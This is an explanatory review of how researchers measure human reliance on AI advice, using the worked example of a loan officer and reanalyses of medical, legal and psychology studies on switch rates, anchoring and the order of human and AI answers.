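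Some papers print the formula differently. Raees and Papangelis have the fraction upside down, which would give Clara 2.5 and make the figure grow as she moved less. Others use absolute values. If Clara reacted to the advice by lowering her estimate to $16,000, the formula above would give −0.4, but absolute values would give 0.4, the same as if she had moved that far towards the AI's estimate.

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. If the AI suggests $20,100 and Clara rounds up to $20,500, the weight is 5. For a yes/no answer, the weight in each disagreement is either 0 or 1, so its average is the switch rate. The weight of advice shares the switch rate's main limitation, which is that it does not show whether the change brought the estimate closer to the truth.

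### Measures of influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, argue that researchers should measure how far an AI changes people's minds, and whether it does so for the better, beyond what chance would produce. They propose 14 measures, some of which are existing measures with new names. "Deference strength", for example, is the number of switches to the AI's answer divided by the number of all cases. The paper equates it with the switch fraction, but the switch fraction divides by the number of initial disagreements only. Clara's deference strength is therefore 14%, while her switch fraction is 41%.

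Two of the measures compare opposite responses to a disagreement. "Automation bias" compares how often people gave in to wrong advice with how often they resisted it. "Self-anchoring bias" compares how often people who started out wrong rejected correct advice with how often they accepted it. Both are odds ratios from the dominance view, and values well above 1 are a warning sign. Clara gave in to wrong advice on 3 files of 100 and resisted it on 9, so her automation bias is (3 ÷ 97) ÷ (9 ÷ 91), or 0.31. Her self-anchoring bias is 1, because when she started out wrong, she rejected correct advice as often as she accepted it.

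These ratios carry almost the same information as RSR and RAIR. By the formula, an automation bias of 1 corresponds to an RSR of 50% (the paper's text wrongly puts it at 0%). Using the whole sample doesn't seem to make the ratios more precise, although Campagner and colleagues prefer them partly for that reason. If Clara judged another 900 files and agreed with the AI on all of them, her automation bias would move from 0.31 to 0.33, but the bank would learn nothing more about how she responds to wrong advice, because the estimate would still rest on 12 files.

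The "influence index" is a more useful addition. It is the agreement between the person's final decisions and the AI minus the agreement between their initial answers and the AI, with both figures corrected for the agreement expected by chance. If Clara and the AI each answer yes and no equally often, her corrected agreement rises from about 0.32 to 0.60, for an index of 0.28. An index of 0 would mean that her corrected agreement did not rise after she saw the advice.

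Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies in which clinicians gave an initial diagnosis, saw an AI's output and then gave a final diagnosis. Three of the studies simulated the AI, and the fourth, on X-rays, used predictions from a trained model.

| | Knee MRI | Heart traces (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 radiologists | 21 medical professionals | 7 orthopaedists | 274 specialists and trainees |
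| Cases | 120 scans | 20 traces | 12 images | Up to 90 video clips |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Agreement rate | 71% | 79% | 72% | 81% |
| Answers changed, as a share of all cases | 6% | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The MRI and X-ray columns best show why it is useful to record initial answers. The agreement rates are almost identical, at 71% and 72%, so the orthopaedists and radiologists would have looked equally reliant on AI if only their final decisions had been recorded. But the orthopaedists changed their answers four times as often as the radiologists. When their initial answer was wrong and the AI was right, the orthopaedists usually accepted its advice, while the radiologists usually rejected it.

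The measures can also reveal differences between groups within a study. In the ECG study, novices changed 25% of their answers after seeing the advice, while experts changed only 6%. Most of the novices' changes were for the better.

Campagner and colleagues also report that explanations made self-anchoring worse in the MRI and ECG studies, but this conclusion is less secure. In the ECG study, participants saw the advice, answered a second time, and only then saw an explanation. Novices changed far fewer answers after the explanation (5%) than after the advice, but by then they agreed with the AI more often. The comparison therefore seems to start from the second answer, after the people who were easiest to persuade had switched, so even a good explanation would produce few changes. A cardiologist had also deliberately made 40% of the explanations wrong or not quite relevant.

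The overall figures do not always fit the breakdowns either. Agreement in the X-ray study is 72% overall but at least 74% in each of the three professional groups, which is impossible if the groups include everyone. The influence index for the MRI study is zero overall but positive in every subgroup. The contrast between the MRI and X-ray studies is large enough to hold despite such discrepancies, but small differences in these tables deserve little weight.

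### What happens when the AI agrees

The switch rate, RAIR and RSR all leave out cases where the initial answer matches the advice. For Clara that is 66 files out of 100, including 8 where she and the AI were both wrong. Without the AI's advice, she might have rechecked the file and noticed a missed payment. A two-step flow records a wrong initial answer, wrong advice and a wrong final answer whether the advice stopped her from checking or made no difference.

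People also sometimes change their answer even though the AI agrees with it. In the X-ray study, the orthopaedists changed 24% of their answers but switched to the AI's answer in only 19% of cases. Because the question was yes/no, the remaining 5% must be changes away from an answer the AI shared. With seven doctors and 12 images, that is about four decisions. Campagner and colleagues suggest that doctors who are unsure of themselves may begin to doubt the AI because it agrees with them. Four decisions are far too few to establish this, but they show that the outcomes Schemmer and colleagues set aside can occur in practice.

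Researchers can learn something from cases of agreement by asking for a confidence rating with each answer. Campagner and colleagues use these ratings in their "appropriate reliance level". When the person's first answer and the advice are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the person's confidence rises after the advice. When both are wrong and the person's answer stays wrong, the case counts only if confidence falls. They add these appropriate cases to those in which the person adopted correct advice or overcame wrong advice, then divide by the total number of cases.

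The idea is reasonable, but the scoring can penalise people who are confident and correct. A radiologist who gives the correct diagnosis with the highest possible confidence, and then sees the AI agree, cannot become more confident, so the case does not count as appropriate reliance. Appropriate reliance in the MRI study was only 28%, which the researchers take as evidence that the radiologists overlooked correct advice too often. Yet the rate of agreement with the AI, and the error rate among those agreements, imply that about 65% of the final diagnoses were correct and matched the AI. More than a third of all diagnoses must therefore have met both conditions without being counted as appropriate reliance.

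The same problem affects "appropriate influence", which compares this level with what chance would produce. The calculation assumes that confidence always rises or falls, with equal probability, and never stays the same. If many clinicians entered the same rating twice, they would appear to do worse than chance. The MRI study's score of −0.59 may largely reflect such unchanged ratings, so it does not show that the radiologists would have done better by changing their confidence at random.

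### Small denominators

Excluding the cases of agreement also leaves little data. Clara's RSR of 75% is based on 12 files, and one more mistake would have lowered it to 67%. The fewer mistakes she and the AI make, the fewer informative files remain. If each made five mistakes in 100, and never on the same file, RAIR and RSR would each be based on five files.

Schemmer and colleagues chose which reviews to show so that participants would see enough wrong advice. Their AI was right about 86% of reviews, so a random set of 16 would have contained about two with wrong advice. They selected eight with right advice and eight with wrong advice. Participants' initial answers were right slightly more than half the time, so each measure still relied on only about four cases per person. The selection also meant that the advice was right only half the time. Participants did not know the AI's accuracy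 and got no feedback after two practice reviews, but some may still have noticed how often its advice looked wrong. Participants' RAIR might have been higher if the advice had been right as often as usual.

Pooling many people's decisions provides more cases, but splitting them into subgroups quickly leaves few in each. For the specialists in the X-ray study, the 95% confidence interval for automation bias runs from 0.10 to 2.64, so they may have resisted wrong advice most of the time or followed it most of the time. A RAIR or RSR is hard to interpret without its denominator.

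RAIR is also hard to compare between people because each person's score comes from a different set of cases, those the person first got wrong. A novice's set includes many easy cases, on which correct advice may be easy to recognise as correct, while an expert's consists mostly of hard ones. An expert with a lower RAIR than a novice may therefore be less willing to take advice, or may have received advice that was harder to recognise as correct. Comparing the two only on cases that both got wrong would be fairer, but it would shrink the denominators further.

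### Is the initial answer what the person would have decided alone?

All these measures use the initial answer as a stand-in for the decision the person would have made without the AI. But a person who knows that advice is coming may answer differently. An officer with one minute per file, for example, might guess hastily, which would inflate the switch rate. Committing to an answer can also have the opposite effect, by making a person reluctant to change it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first changes the task and may have caused the low RAIR in their experiment. They call their measurement an approximation of real behaviour.

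The two-step flow also gives people a second look at the case, which can change even a careful initial answer. In the endoscopy study, clinicians watched a video clip, recorded a diagnosis, and then watched the clip again with the AI's marks on it. Some may have noticed a lesion only because they were watching for the second time, but in the measures all such changes are counted as effects of the AI. Suppose that Clara would have made 4 of her 11 good switches just by rereading the files. The advice would then have caused only 7 of them, but her RAIR would still be 50%.

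A control group that answers twice without advice would show how many answers change anyway. Researchers could subtract those changes from the ones that follow advice, but only on average, because they could not tell which of Clara's own switches to remove. Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead collecting answers from people who work without AI and using them to build a model that predicts what a person would have answered. Nobody would then have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but the initial answer would be an estimate and could be wrong.

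## What can be measured when the advice arrives with the case?

If Clara had found the AI's prediction at the top of every file, the bank would have no initial answers from her. Suppose her final decisions had still been the same as before. The bank could then sort her 100 files into only four groups: 69 on which she followed right advice, 11 on which she rejected right advice, 11 on which she followed wrong advice, and 9 on which she rejected wrong advice.

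The bank can still compute her agreement rate (80%) and accuracy (78%) from these counts. It can also measure over-reliance and under-reliance in the broad sense, because it knows that she accepted 11 of the 20 wrong recommendations and rejected 11 of the 80 right ones. It cannot compute any measure that starts from an initial disagreement, including the switch rate, RAIR and RSR.

### Three officers with the same record

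Two colleagues, Dan and Eva, judge the same 100 files with the same AI predictions displayed. The advice is wrong on 20 files and right on 80. Dan alone would have been right on all 20 files with wrong advice, but the advice misleads him on 11, so he gets 9 right. On the 80 files with right advice, he would have made 30 mistakes alone, but the advice corrects 19 of them, so he gets 69 right. Eva never looks at the predictions, and her own answers also happen to be right on 9 of the 20 files and 69 of the 80.

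| | Clara | Dan | Eva | Visible in a one-step flow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% | 78% | Yes |
| Wrong advice accepted | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | Yes |
| Right advice rejected | 11 of 80 | 11 of 80 | 11 of 80 | Yes |
| Accuracy without the AI | 70% | 70% | 78% | No |
| Switch rate | 41% | 60% | 0% | No |
| RAIR | 50% | 63% | 0% | No |
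| RSR | 75% | 45% | 100% | No |

The three officers would look identical to the bank, even though Dan needs protection from the AI's errors and Eva, who doesn't read its predictions, might do better if she did. Statisticians call this an identification problem, which means that more data of the same kind would not help the bank tell the officers apart.

The record does set some limits if we assume that nobody abandons an answer that matches the AI's advice. Clara would then have got the 11 files on which she rejected right advice wrong alone, and the 9 on which she rejected wrong advice right. Her RAIR could be anywhere from 0% to 86%, her RSR from 45% to 100%, and her switch rate from 0% to 80%. These ranges are too wide to help much in deciding how to train her.

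### How following advice turns into accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what the four visible counts imply for accuracy. In a yes/no task, a person ends up right either by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that the person follows, and b the share of wrong advice that the person follows. Right advice makes up p of all cases and the person follows a of it, which contributes p × a. Wrong advice makes up the remaining 1 − p, and the person rejects 1 − b of it. Adding the two contributions gives:

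accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

For Clara this is 0.8 × 69/80 + 0.2 × 9/20 = 0.69 + 0.09 = 0.78. The formula works only for tasks with two possible answers, because when there are more, a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still choose another wrong one.

Now suppose an officer cannot tell right advice from wrong and follows some share f of it at random. Then a and b both equal f, and the formula becomes:

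accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × f

If p is above one half, 2p − 1 is positive, so accuracy rises as f increases. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, an officer who follows half its advice at random can expect to be right on 50% of files, while an officer who follows 90% of it at random can expect to be right on 74%. The second officer is more accurate because they follow more advice that is usually right, even though they understand the files no better than the first.

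An explanation that raises accuracy may therefore only have made people more compliant. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is right in 70 of 100 cases and people who follow half its recommendations at random, so their decisions are 50% accurate. With one explanation, people follow 30 recommendations, all right, and reject the other 70, including all 30 wrong ones. With another, they follow 90 recommendations, including all 30 wrong ones, and reject 10 right ones. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but only the first explanation has helped people spot the AI's errors.

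The proportion of advice that is right also affects how good people's rejections look. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so overriding it at random would have introduced three errors for each one corrected. Participants rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, which shows some ability to tell them apart. Their overrides still lowered accuracy, from the AI's 75% to about 64%.

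Rejecting too much advice rules out complementary performance. Suppose the bank's AI makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and an officer rejects 40, including all 20 errors. The other 20 rejected recommendations were right, so the officer scores 80%, the same as the AI. Anyone who rejects more than 40 must do worse than the AI, even if they catch every error. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the limit falls to 20 rejections.

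Schoeffer and colleagues define under-reliance as following a share of the advice that is below the AI's accuracy, and over-reliance as following a share above it. Clara followed 80% of the advice from an AI with 80% accuracy, so by this definition her level of reliance is ideal, although she made 22 mistakes. To capture such mistakes, they add a measure of quality, Q, which ranges from 0, if the person's accuracy is the worst possible for the amount of advice followed, to 1, if it is the best possible. Clara followed 80 recommendations, so her accuracy could have been anywhere from 60% to 100%, and her actual accuracy of 78% gives a Q of 0.45.

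They present Q as independent of the AI's accuracy and therefore comparable between studies, but the Q expected from guessing depends on how much of the advice a person follows. Someone who followed 80% of this AI's advice at random could expect 68% accuracy, for a Q of 0.2, while someone who followed 50% at random could expect a Q of 0.5. Clara's Q of 0.45 is much better than guessing for someone who follows as much advice as she does, but it would be worse than guessing if she followed only half.

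The same problem affects their reanalysis of earlier experiments. They calculate a Q of 0.29 for one group in an experiment on interactive explanations, where guessing would have produced about 0.33, and a Q of 0.53 for the group without explanations in an experiment on gender bias, where guessing would have produced about 0.43. The contrast is clearer in the shares a and b. In the first experiment, participants followed about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice, so they showed no sign of telling right advice from wrong. In the second, they followed 67% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice.

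### Comparing with people who had no advice

None of these calculations shows what people would have decided alone. The most direct way to find out is to have a randomly chosen group judge the same files without the predictions. The bank would still run the AI on those files but hide the output from that group.

Suppose officers like Clara do this. On average, they are right on 58 of the 80 files where the hidden prediction is right, and on 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. When such officers can see the predictions, they are right on 69 and 9 of these files, respectively. The advice therefore leads to 11 more correct decisions where the prediction is right and 3 fewer where it is wrong. They also agree with the AI on 80 files instead of 66, so they switch on 14 of 34 disagreements, which recovers the switch rate of 41%.

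Without the AI, officers like Dan would be right on 50 of the 80 files and on all 20 of the others, so their overall accuracy would be 70%, the same as for officers like Clara. Researchers who report only the comparison group's overall accuracy would therefore miss the difference between them. They need to report it separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

This method assumes that the two groups are alike, which random assignment makes plausible for averages but not for individuals. The bank would learn how officers like Clara respond to advice on average, but not which of Clara's own decisions the advice changed. The method also assumes that advice never makes anyone abandon an answer that matches the AI's. If officers switched towards the AI's answer on 16 files and away from it on 2, the comparison would show only the net change of 14. A few doctors in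 the X-ray study seemed to switch away in this way, which suggests that the assumption can fail, though rarely.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes the same assumption, under the name monotonicity, to estimate the effect of advice on the decisions that yield to it. Advice does not change the accuracy of decisions that would match the algorithm with or without it, or of decisions that would depart from the algorithm either way, so the whole change in accuracy must come from the decisions that yield. For officers like Clara, accuracy rises by 8 points and 14% of decisions yield, so accuracy on the yielding decisions rises by 8/14, or 57 points (from 3 correct out of 14 to 11 out of 14).

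It compares someone who has seen the algorithm's advice on every case so far with someone who has never seen it. This matters because experience with an AI may change how people judge later cases alone. An officer who learns from the predictions to worry about missed payments will also worry about them in files without predictions. If the bank randomly chose which files to show with predictions, the AI would therefore still influence its "unaided" decisions.

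Court cases add a further complication: the right answer is partly missing, because nobody observes how a detained person would have behaved if released. *Triage Score* (2026) considers judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation about an arrestee in a random subset of cases, and compares the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm and the algorithm alone. It assumes that the recommendation affects the arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told the arrestee about the score. It also assumes that, after allowing for the recorded facts and the recommendation, the judge's decision has no further connection with how the arrestee would behave. That is a strong assumption, since a common reason for keeping a judge is that judges notice things the records leave out.

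### Giving the same case different advice

Researchers can also vary the advice. Suppose 100 officers judge a file with a prediction of default and 90 refuse the loan, while another 100 judge the same file with a prediction of repayment and 40 refuse. If the advice never pushes an officer toward the opposite decision, 40% of officers would refuse whatever the AI predicted, 10% would lend whatever it predicted, and the other 50% would follow the prediction.

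This shows how much the advice matters for that file, but not which prediction changed the officers' decisions. Perhaps all of the 50% would have refused without advice, so only the prediction of repayment had an effect. A third group, given no advice, would show how much each prediction mattered. If 70 of its 100 members refused, the prediction of default must have turned 20% of officers towards refusal, and the prediction of repayment 30% towards lending.

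The method needs two credible predictions for one case, and an AI normally gives one. An experimenter can invent the other, but a bank could hardly show invented predictions to officers deciding on real loans. The experimenter can instead use several AI models that disagree, but people may then also respond to how good each model seems.

### Inferring the hidden answer

A statistical model can estimate how people would have answered without the advice, using other decisions they made without help. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, built such a model for an experiment in which 60 participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, bear and truck. In each of four blocks, participants judged 48 pictures with an AI's suggestions beside them and 16 without, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

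The model uses the unaided answers to estimate each participant's ability and each picture's difficulty. Together these give the probability, θ, that a participant would recognise a particular picture alone. The model then assumes that a participant who has help still forms an answer of their own. If that answer matches the AI's suggestion, the participant keeps it. If not, the participant switches with probability α, which is the hidden switch rate. When the AI is right, this gives:

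probability of a right final answer = θ + (1 − θ) × α

Suppose a participant would recognise 60% of a set of pictures alone, and recognises 80% when the AI's suggestions are correct. The suggestions have corrected half of the 40% that the participant would have missed, so α is 0.5.

When the AI is wrong, the estimate of reliance depends on which mistakes people would make on their own. The model spreads a participant's errors evenly over the 15 wrong categories. A participant who errs on 40% of pictures would therefore choose the AI's wrong category independently less than 3% of the time, and the model attributes nearly all matches beyond that rate to reliance. But a blurred dog may look like a bear to both the participant and the AI. If so, the model will count some shared errors as reliance.

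The model lets α vary with the participant's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's general quality, but not with whether the advice is right. A participant who rejects the AI's suggestion of "bear" after noticing a collar is using information that the model leaves out. The estimates can show that people rely more on a confident AI, but not whether they recognize its confident mistakes.

To test the model, Tejeda and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 75 other people answered before seeing the suggestions, so that their switches were visible. In both experiments, people switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when they had one of the more accurate AI models, though the sizes of these differences did not match exactly. This is good evidence that the model captures the main influences on reliance, but weaker evidence that a particular value of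 α is correct, since having to answer first may have changed how people behaved.

They also compared participants' inferred strategies with randomly generated ones and found that the average inferred strategy ranked in or near the top 10% for accuracy. Ranking that high is easier than it sounds, because a random strategy may follow the AI more when the AI's confidence is low than when it is high. Participants also learned the right answer after every picture, whereas loan officers do not get this feedback after every decision.

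Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) likewise starts with a model of how people decide alone, then represents different forms of AI assistance as changes to that process. *Mix and Match* allows for distinct types of decision-maker. If half of a bank's officers always switch and the other half never do, an average switch rate of 50% describes none of them. Boidot tested a new model on the data from Tejeda and colleagues, and argues that their account of reliance still needs refinement to explain unexpected results.

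### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong cases

Once researchers have estimated what a person would have answered without the advice, they can ask how much better the person could have used it. Guo and colleagues offer a method in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They object to calling every acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance, because this can lead to contradictory conclusions. A team that does worse than its AI alone seems to have relied on it too little, yet researchers often find that most of the team's errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests it relied too much. Similarly, half of Clara's 22 errors came from accepting wrong advice, but she would have scored higher by accepting all the advice.

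Guo and colleagues treat the final decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. They define reliance as the switch rate, the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ. They compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases of that kind. The rational decision-maker's switch rate is the appropriate level of reliance. A person who switches more often over-relies, and one who switches less often under-relies.

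Suppose that 21 of Clara's 34 disagreements with the AI concern salaried applicants, and that the AI is right on 18 of these. The other 13 concern self-employed applicants, and Clara is right on 9 of them. Suppose also that nothing else in the files helps predict who is right. A rational decision-maker would follow the AI on the salaried applicants and Clara on the self-employed. The table gives the framework's four scores.

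| Score | How to obtain it | Right files out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow whichever side is better overall, here the AI | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | Choose the better side for each kind of file | 85 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Switch only as often as Clara did (14 times), but on the best files for it | 80 |
| Actual performance | Clara's own decisions | 78 |

Clara falls seven files short of the rational benchmark. Five of these are reliance loss, because she switched 14 times when the appropriate number was 21, a rate of 41% instead of 62%. The other two are discrimination loss, because she did not make her 14 switches where they would have helped most. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that a rational decision-maker could gain over the baseline, here five files, which gives a reliance loss of 1.0 and a discrimination loss of 0.4. The bank should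 first persuade Clara to accept the AI's advice more often, and only then work on her choice of files.

Measuring the loss in right decisions has an advantage over comparing switch rates. If Clara and the AI were both guessing, her score would be the same however often she switched, so it would make no sense to criticise her for switching too often or too seldom.

The framework does not solve the identification problem, because it assumes the person's own answer is known. For two of the experiments they reanalyse, Guo and colleagues model this answer as a draw from the distribution of human answers to the same question. They can then calculate how well people in general could have combined their views with the AI's, but a participant who appears to have switched answers may only have answered differently from other people.

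Their main results also use a generous benchmark. When every case is a different text, there are too few similar cases to estimate how often each side is right. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the observed data as if they were complete, so the rational decision-maker in effect knows which side is right each time. On Clara's files, this would raise the benchmark from 85 to 92. They report that their conclusions hold under a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases.

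In one of the reanalysed experiments, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing for complementary performance, though it could still compare ways of presenting advice. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw highlighted words, which Guo and colleagues attribute to lower discrimination loss. This is puzzling, since one overall accuracy figure cannot show which recommendations are wrong. They suggest that the figure helped people judge how the AI's answers relate to the truth, but they did not test this.

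The reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) has clearer practical consequences. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal. However, this reduced their performance very little, and most of the reduction came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Participants therefore needed help recognising the questions it was likely to get wrong, and a general warning to trust it less would have achieved almost nothing.

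The third reanalysis examined an experiment on predicting rearrest that used both flows. Reliance loss was lower when people answered first, but discrimination loss was slightly higher.

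## Why would the order of human and AI answers change a decision?

The rearrest experiment suggests that the order of answers affects how people use advice, as well as what researchers can measure. Psychologists have proposed several explanations. Most imply that people who answer first will follow advice less, but one implies that they may follow it more, and another that they will be better at choosing which advice to follow. The best evidence on these explanations comes from experiments in which people, rather than AI, gave the advice.

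### Anchoring on the advice

Anchoring means staying too close to a value one has already considered. Suppose Clara is estimating how much an applicant can afford to borrow, and her screen already shows the AI's figure of $30,000. She may start from that number, adjust it until the result seems plausible, and stop too early. If people anchor on the advice, they should therefore agree with it more often in a one-step flow, whether it is right or wrong.

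Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, trace part of the effect to a reluctance to make adjustments that seem extreme. In six of their seven studies, people were less likely to adjust beyond a certain amount when that amount was close to the largest adjustment allowed. If the same holds for lending software, Clara would be less willing to cut the AI's figure by $6,000 on a screen that allows changes of up to $8,000 than on one that allows up to $20,000.

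Moving towards advice is not in itself a mistake. Collins points out in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that many anchors are sensible starting points, such as the price of the house next door when someone is valuing a house. To show a bias, an experiment has to separate people's deliberate use of advice from an influence they don't notice.

In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006), students guessed the years of 100 historical events and saw another student's guesses as advice. In the third experiment, 88 students made two guesses for each event, their "own" guess, which was supposed to ignore the advice, and a final guess that could use it. Half gave their own guess before seeing the advice. The other half saw the advice first and then had to give the guess they would have made without it.

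| Median distance from the advice | Own guess before advice | Own guess after advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Own" guess | 55 years | 20 years |
| Final guess | 21 years | 12 years |

The students who had already seen the advice could not set it aside. Their supposedly independent guesses were about as close to the advice as the final guesses of the other group, who used it deliberately.

Seeing the advice first also made it more convincing. All the students estimated the probability that the true year lay within a certain range around the adviser's guess. Both groups had the same information by then, but the average estimate was 54% in the advice-first group and 49% in the other. (The range contained the true year for only 15 of the 100 events.) Koehler and Beauregard call this effect an illusion of confirmation, because people treat their own guess as independent support for the advice that shaped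 it. The gap between the groups disappeared once the analysis controlled for how close each student's own guess was to the advice.

This is a problem for any bank that hopes to recover missing initial answers by asking officers what they would have decided alone. When the weight of advice was calculated from the guesses students gave as their own, it was 0.32 for those who saw the advice first and 0.38 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the advice-first students did not look more reliant on this measure, even though their final answers were closer to the advice.

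Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, had earlier compared the two orders using general knowledge questions with two possible answers. People who saw two advisers' answers before choosing were more overconfident than people who chose first. Koehler and Beauregard note that these participants rated their confidence in their own final choices, which may have differed in accuracy between the groups. Koehler and Beauregard's experiments avoid this problem because everyone rated the same advice.

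### Pushing away from the advice

Early advice can also push people's estimates away from it. In five studies reported in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), people who saw advice first gave fewer estimates close to it than people who answered first and then revised. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of these studies, in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Half saw the advice before the photograph, and half guessed before seeing the advice. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually reasonable.

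Participants who saw the advice first had less confidence in it. They used it as a starting point and then went a little higher or lower. Participants who had already guessed felt confident in the advice and followed it if it was close to their guess, but tended to ignore it if it was far away.

Another of the studies, with 1,232 people, included bad advice, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. When people saw this advice before guessing, it pulled their guesses towards the wrong age and made them less accurate. People who guessed first were more accurate with both good and bad advice, though either order was better than no advice.

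These results seem to conflict with those of Koehler and Beauregard, whose students stayed closer to the advice when they saw it first. The difference probably depends on how far the advice was from what people would have thought anyway. Students who guessed a year unaided were typically about 50 years away from the adviser's answer, so early advice could move them a long way. The median guess of someone's age leaves much less room for that. Early advice may therefore increase agreement when it would have surprised the person and reduce it when it would not. The tendency to move away from advice should also matter more for loan amounts than for yes/no lending decisions, which people can't adjust slightly.

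### Extra weight on one's own answer

People who already have an opinion usually give it more weight than advice, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 37% of the way towards advice when the adviser was described neutrally, 32% when the description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving halfway, which gives both opinions equal weight, is best if two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. People moved slightly less than halfway even when the advice seemed good.

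*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) offers evidence against the explanation that people favour their own judgements because they think they are better than their advisers. Participants learned the right answer after each trial, and in one experiment they also received information about their own and the adviser's accuracy. They still favoured their own judgements without good reason, and missed an average of 13% of the possible gains in accuracy. Telling Clara how accurate the AI is may therefore not be enough to make her weigh its advice properly.

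A different explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. If so, Clara may discount the AI's advice even in a one-step flow, since she can form a view as she reads the file without being asked for one. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested this by having students estimate the calories in foods using other people's estimates. Some students knew which food each question was about, while others saw only a code letter and so had no basis for an opinion of their own.

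| Average error, in calories | Knew the food | Saw only a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: students who knew the food recorded an initial estimate | 76.2 | 66.0 |
| Study 2: nobody recorded an initial estimate | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| Study 3: students who saw a letter later learned the food's name and could revise | 78.2 | 63.9, then 66.2 |

Students made worse estimates when they knew what the food was. In the first study, those who knew kept their initial estimate 52.5% of the time and so wasted much of the information in the other estimates. Their final estimates were about as accurate as the average of two randomly chosen opinions, although they had six, including their own.

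Recording an initial estimate seems to have made no difference, since errors were almost identical in the first two studies. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form private opinions without being asked and then favour advice close to those opinions. If so, one-step and two-step flows are more alike than egocentric discounting would lead us to expect. But the two studies had different participants, so comparing them could easily have missed a modest effect.

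The third study shows that timing can still matter. Students who first made an estimate from the advice alone changed it about 80% of the time after learning the food's name, but they remained more accurate than those who knew the name from the start. A bank could hardly copy this procedure, because an officer who saw one prediction and no file could only repeat the prediction, whereas these students could average five opinions.

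### Commitment and effort

The act of choosing may reduce the influence of later evidence. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, participants saw two successive streams of evidence and then gave an estimate. On some trials, they also made a choice after the first stream. The second stream influenced their estimates less on those trials, in both a numerical and a perceptual task. Because participants saw the first stream on every trial, the difference seems to come from making the choice. The later evidence was not advice, however, so the result supports this explanation only indirectly.

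*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists related reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including reluctance to waste the effort already spent and discomfort at contradicting themselves. It also cites evidence that people regret a decision more when they have reversed it, even if the reversal improved the result. All of this should make people less likely to switch answers in a two-step flow.

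Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that commitment explains their results, because their students answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for accuracy. But the bank stores both of Clara's answers, and her manager may ask why she changed her mind. Commitment could therefore be stronger at work than in most experiments.

The effort of rechecking would have a similar effect. Fogliato and colleagues liken reopening a finished analysis to returning to a task after an interruption. If Clara has closed a 40-page file, checking the AI's prediction means finding the relevant pages again, while keeping her answer takes no effort. In a one-step flow, she can check the prediction as she reads. But she can also save effort by copying it and skipping most of the file, which would again produce more agreement. The experiments on human advice provide little evidence about effort, because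 guessing an age or a date takes only seconds.

### Studying the case before the advice

Supporters of two-step flows often hope that answering first will make people study the case more closely. Closer study could make Clara more committed to her answer, because she would have found reasons for it, or more open to the AI's, because she would know where her analysis was weak. For example, if she had noticed that a self-employed applicant's income was hard to verify, she might take a prediction of default more seriously.

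In experiments by Rader and colleagues, participants who saw the advice first were more likely to look for additional cues than participants who had already answered, apparently because they wanted to check the advice. This counts against the assumption that people study a case less when they see the advice first. Whether answering first leads to closer study may depend on what there is to look up and on whether people expect to use the advice in place of their own work.

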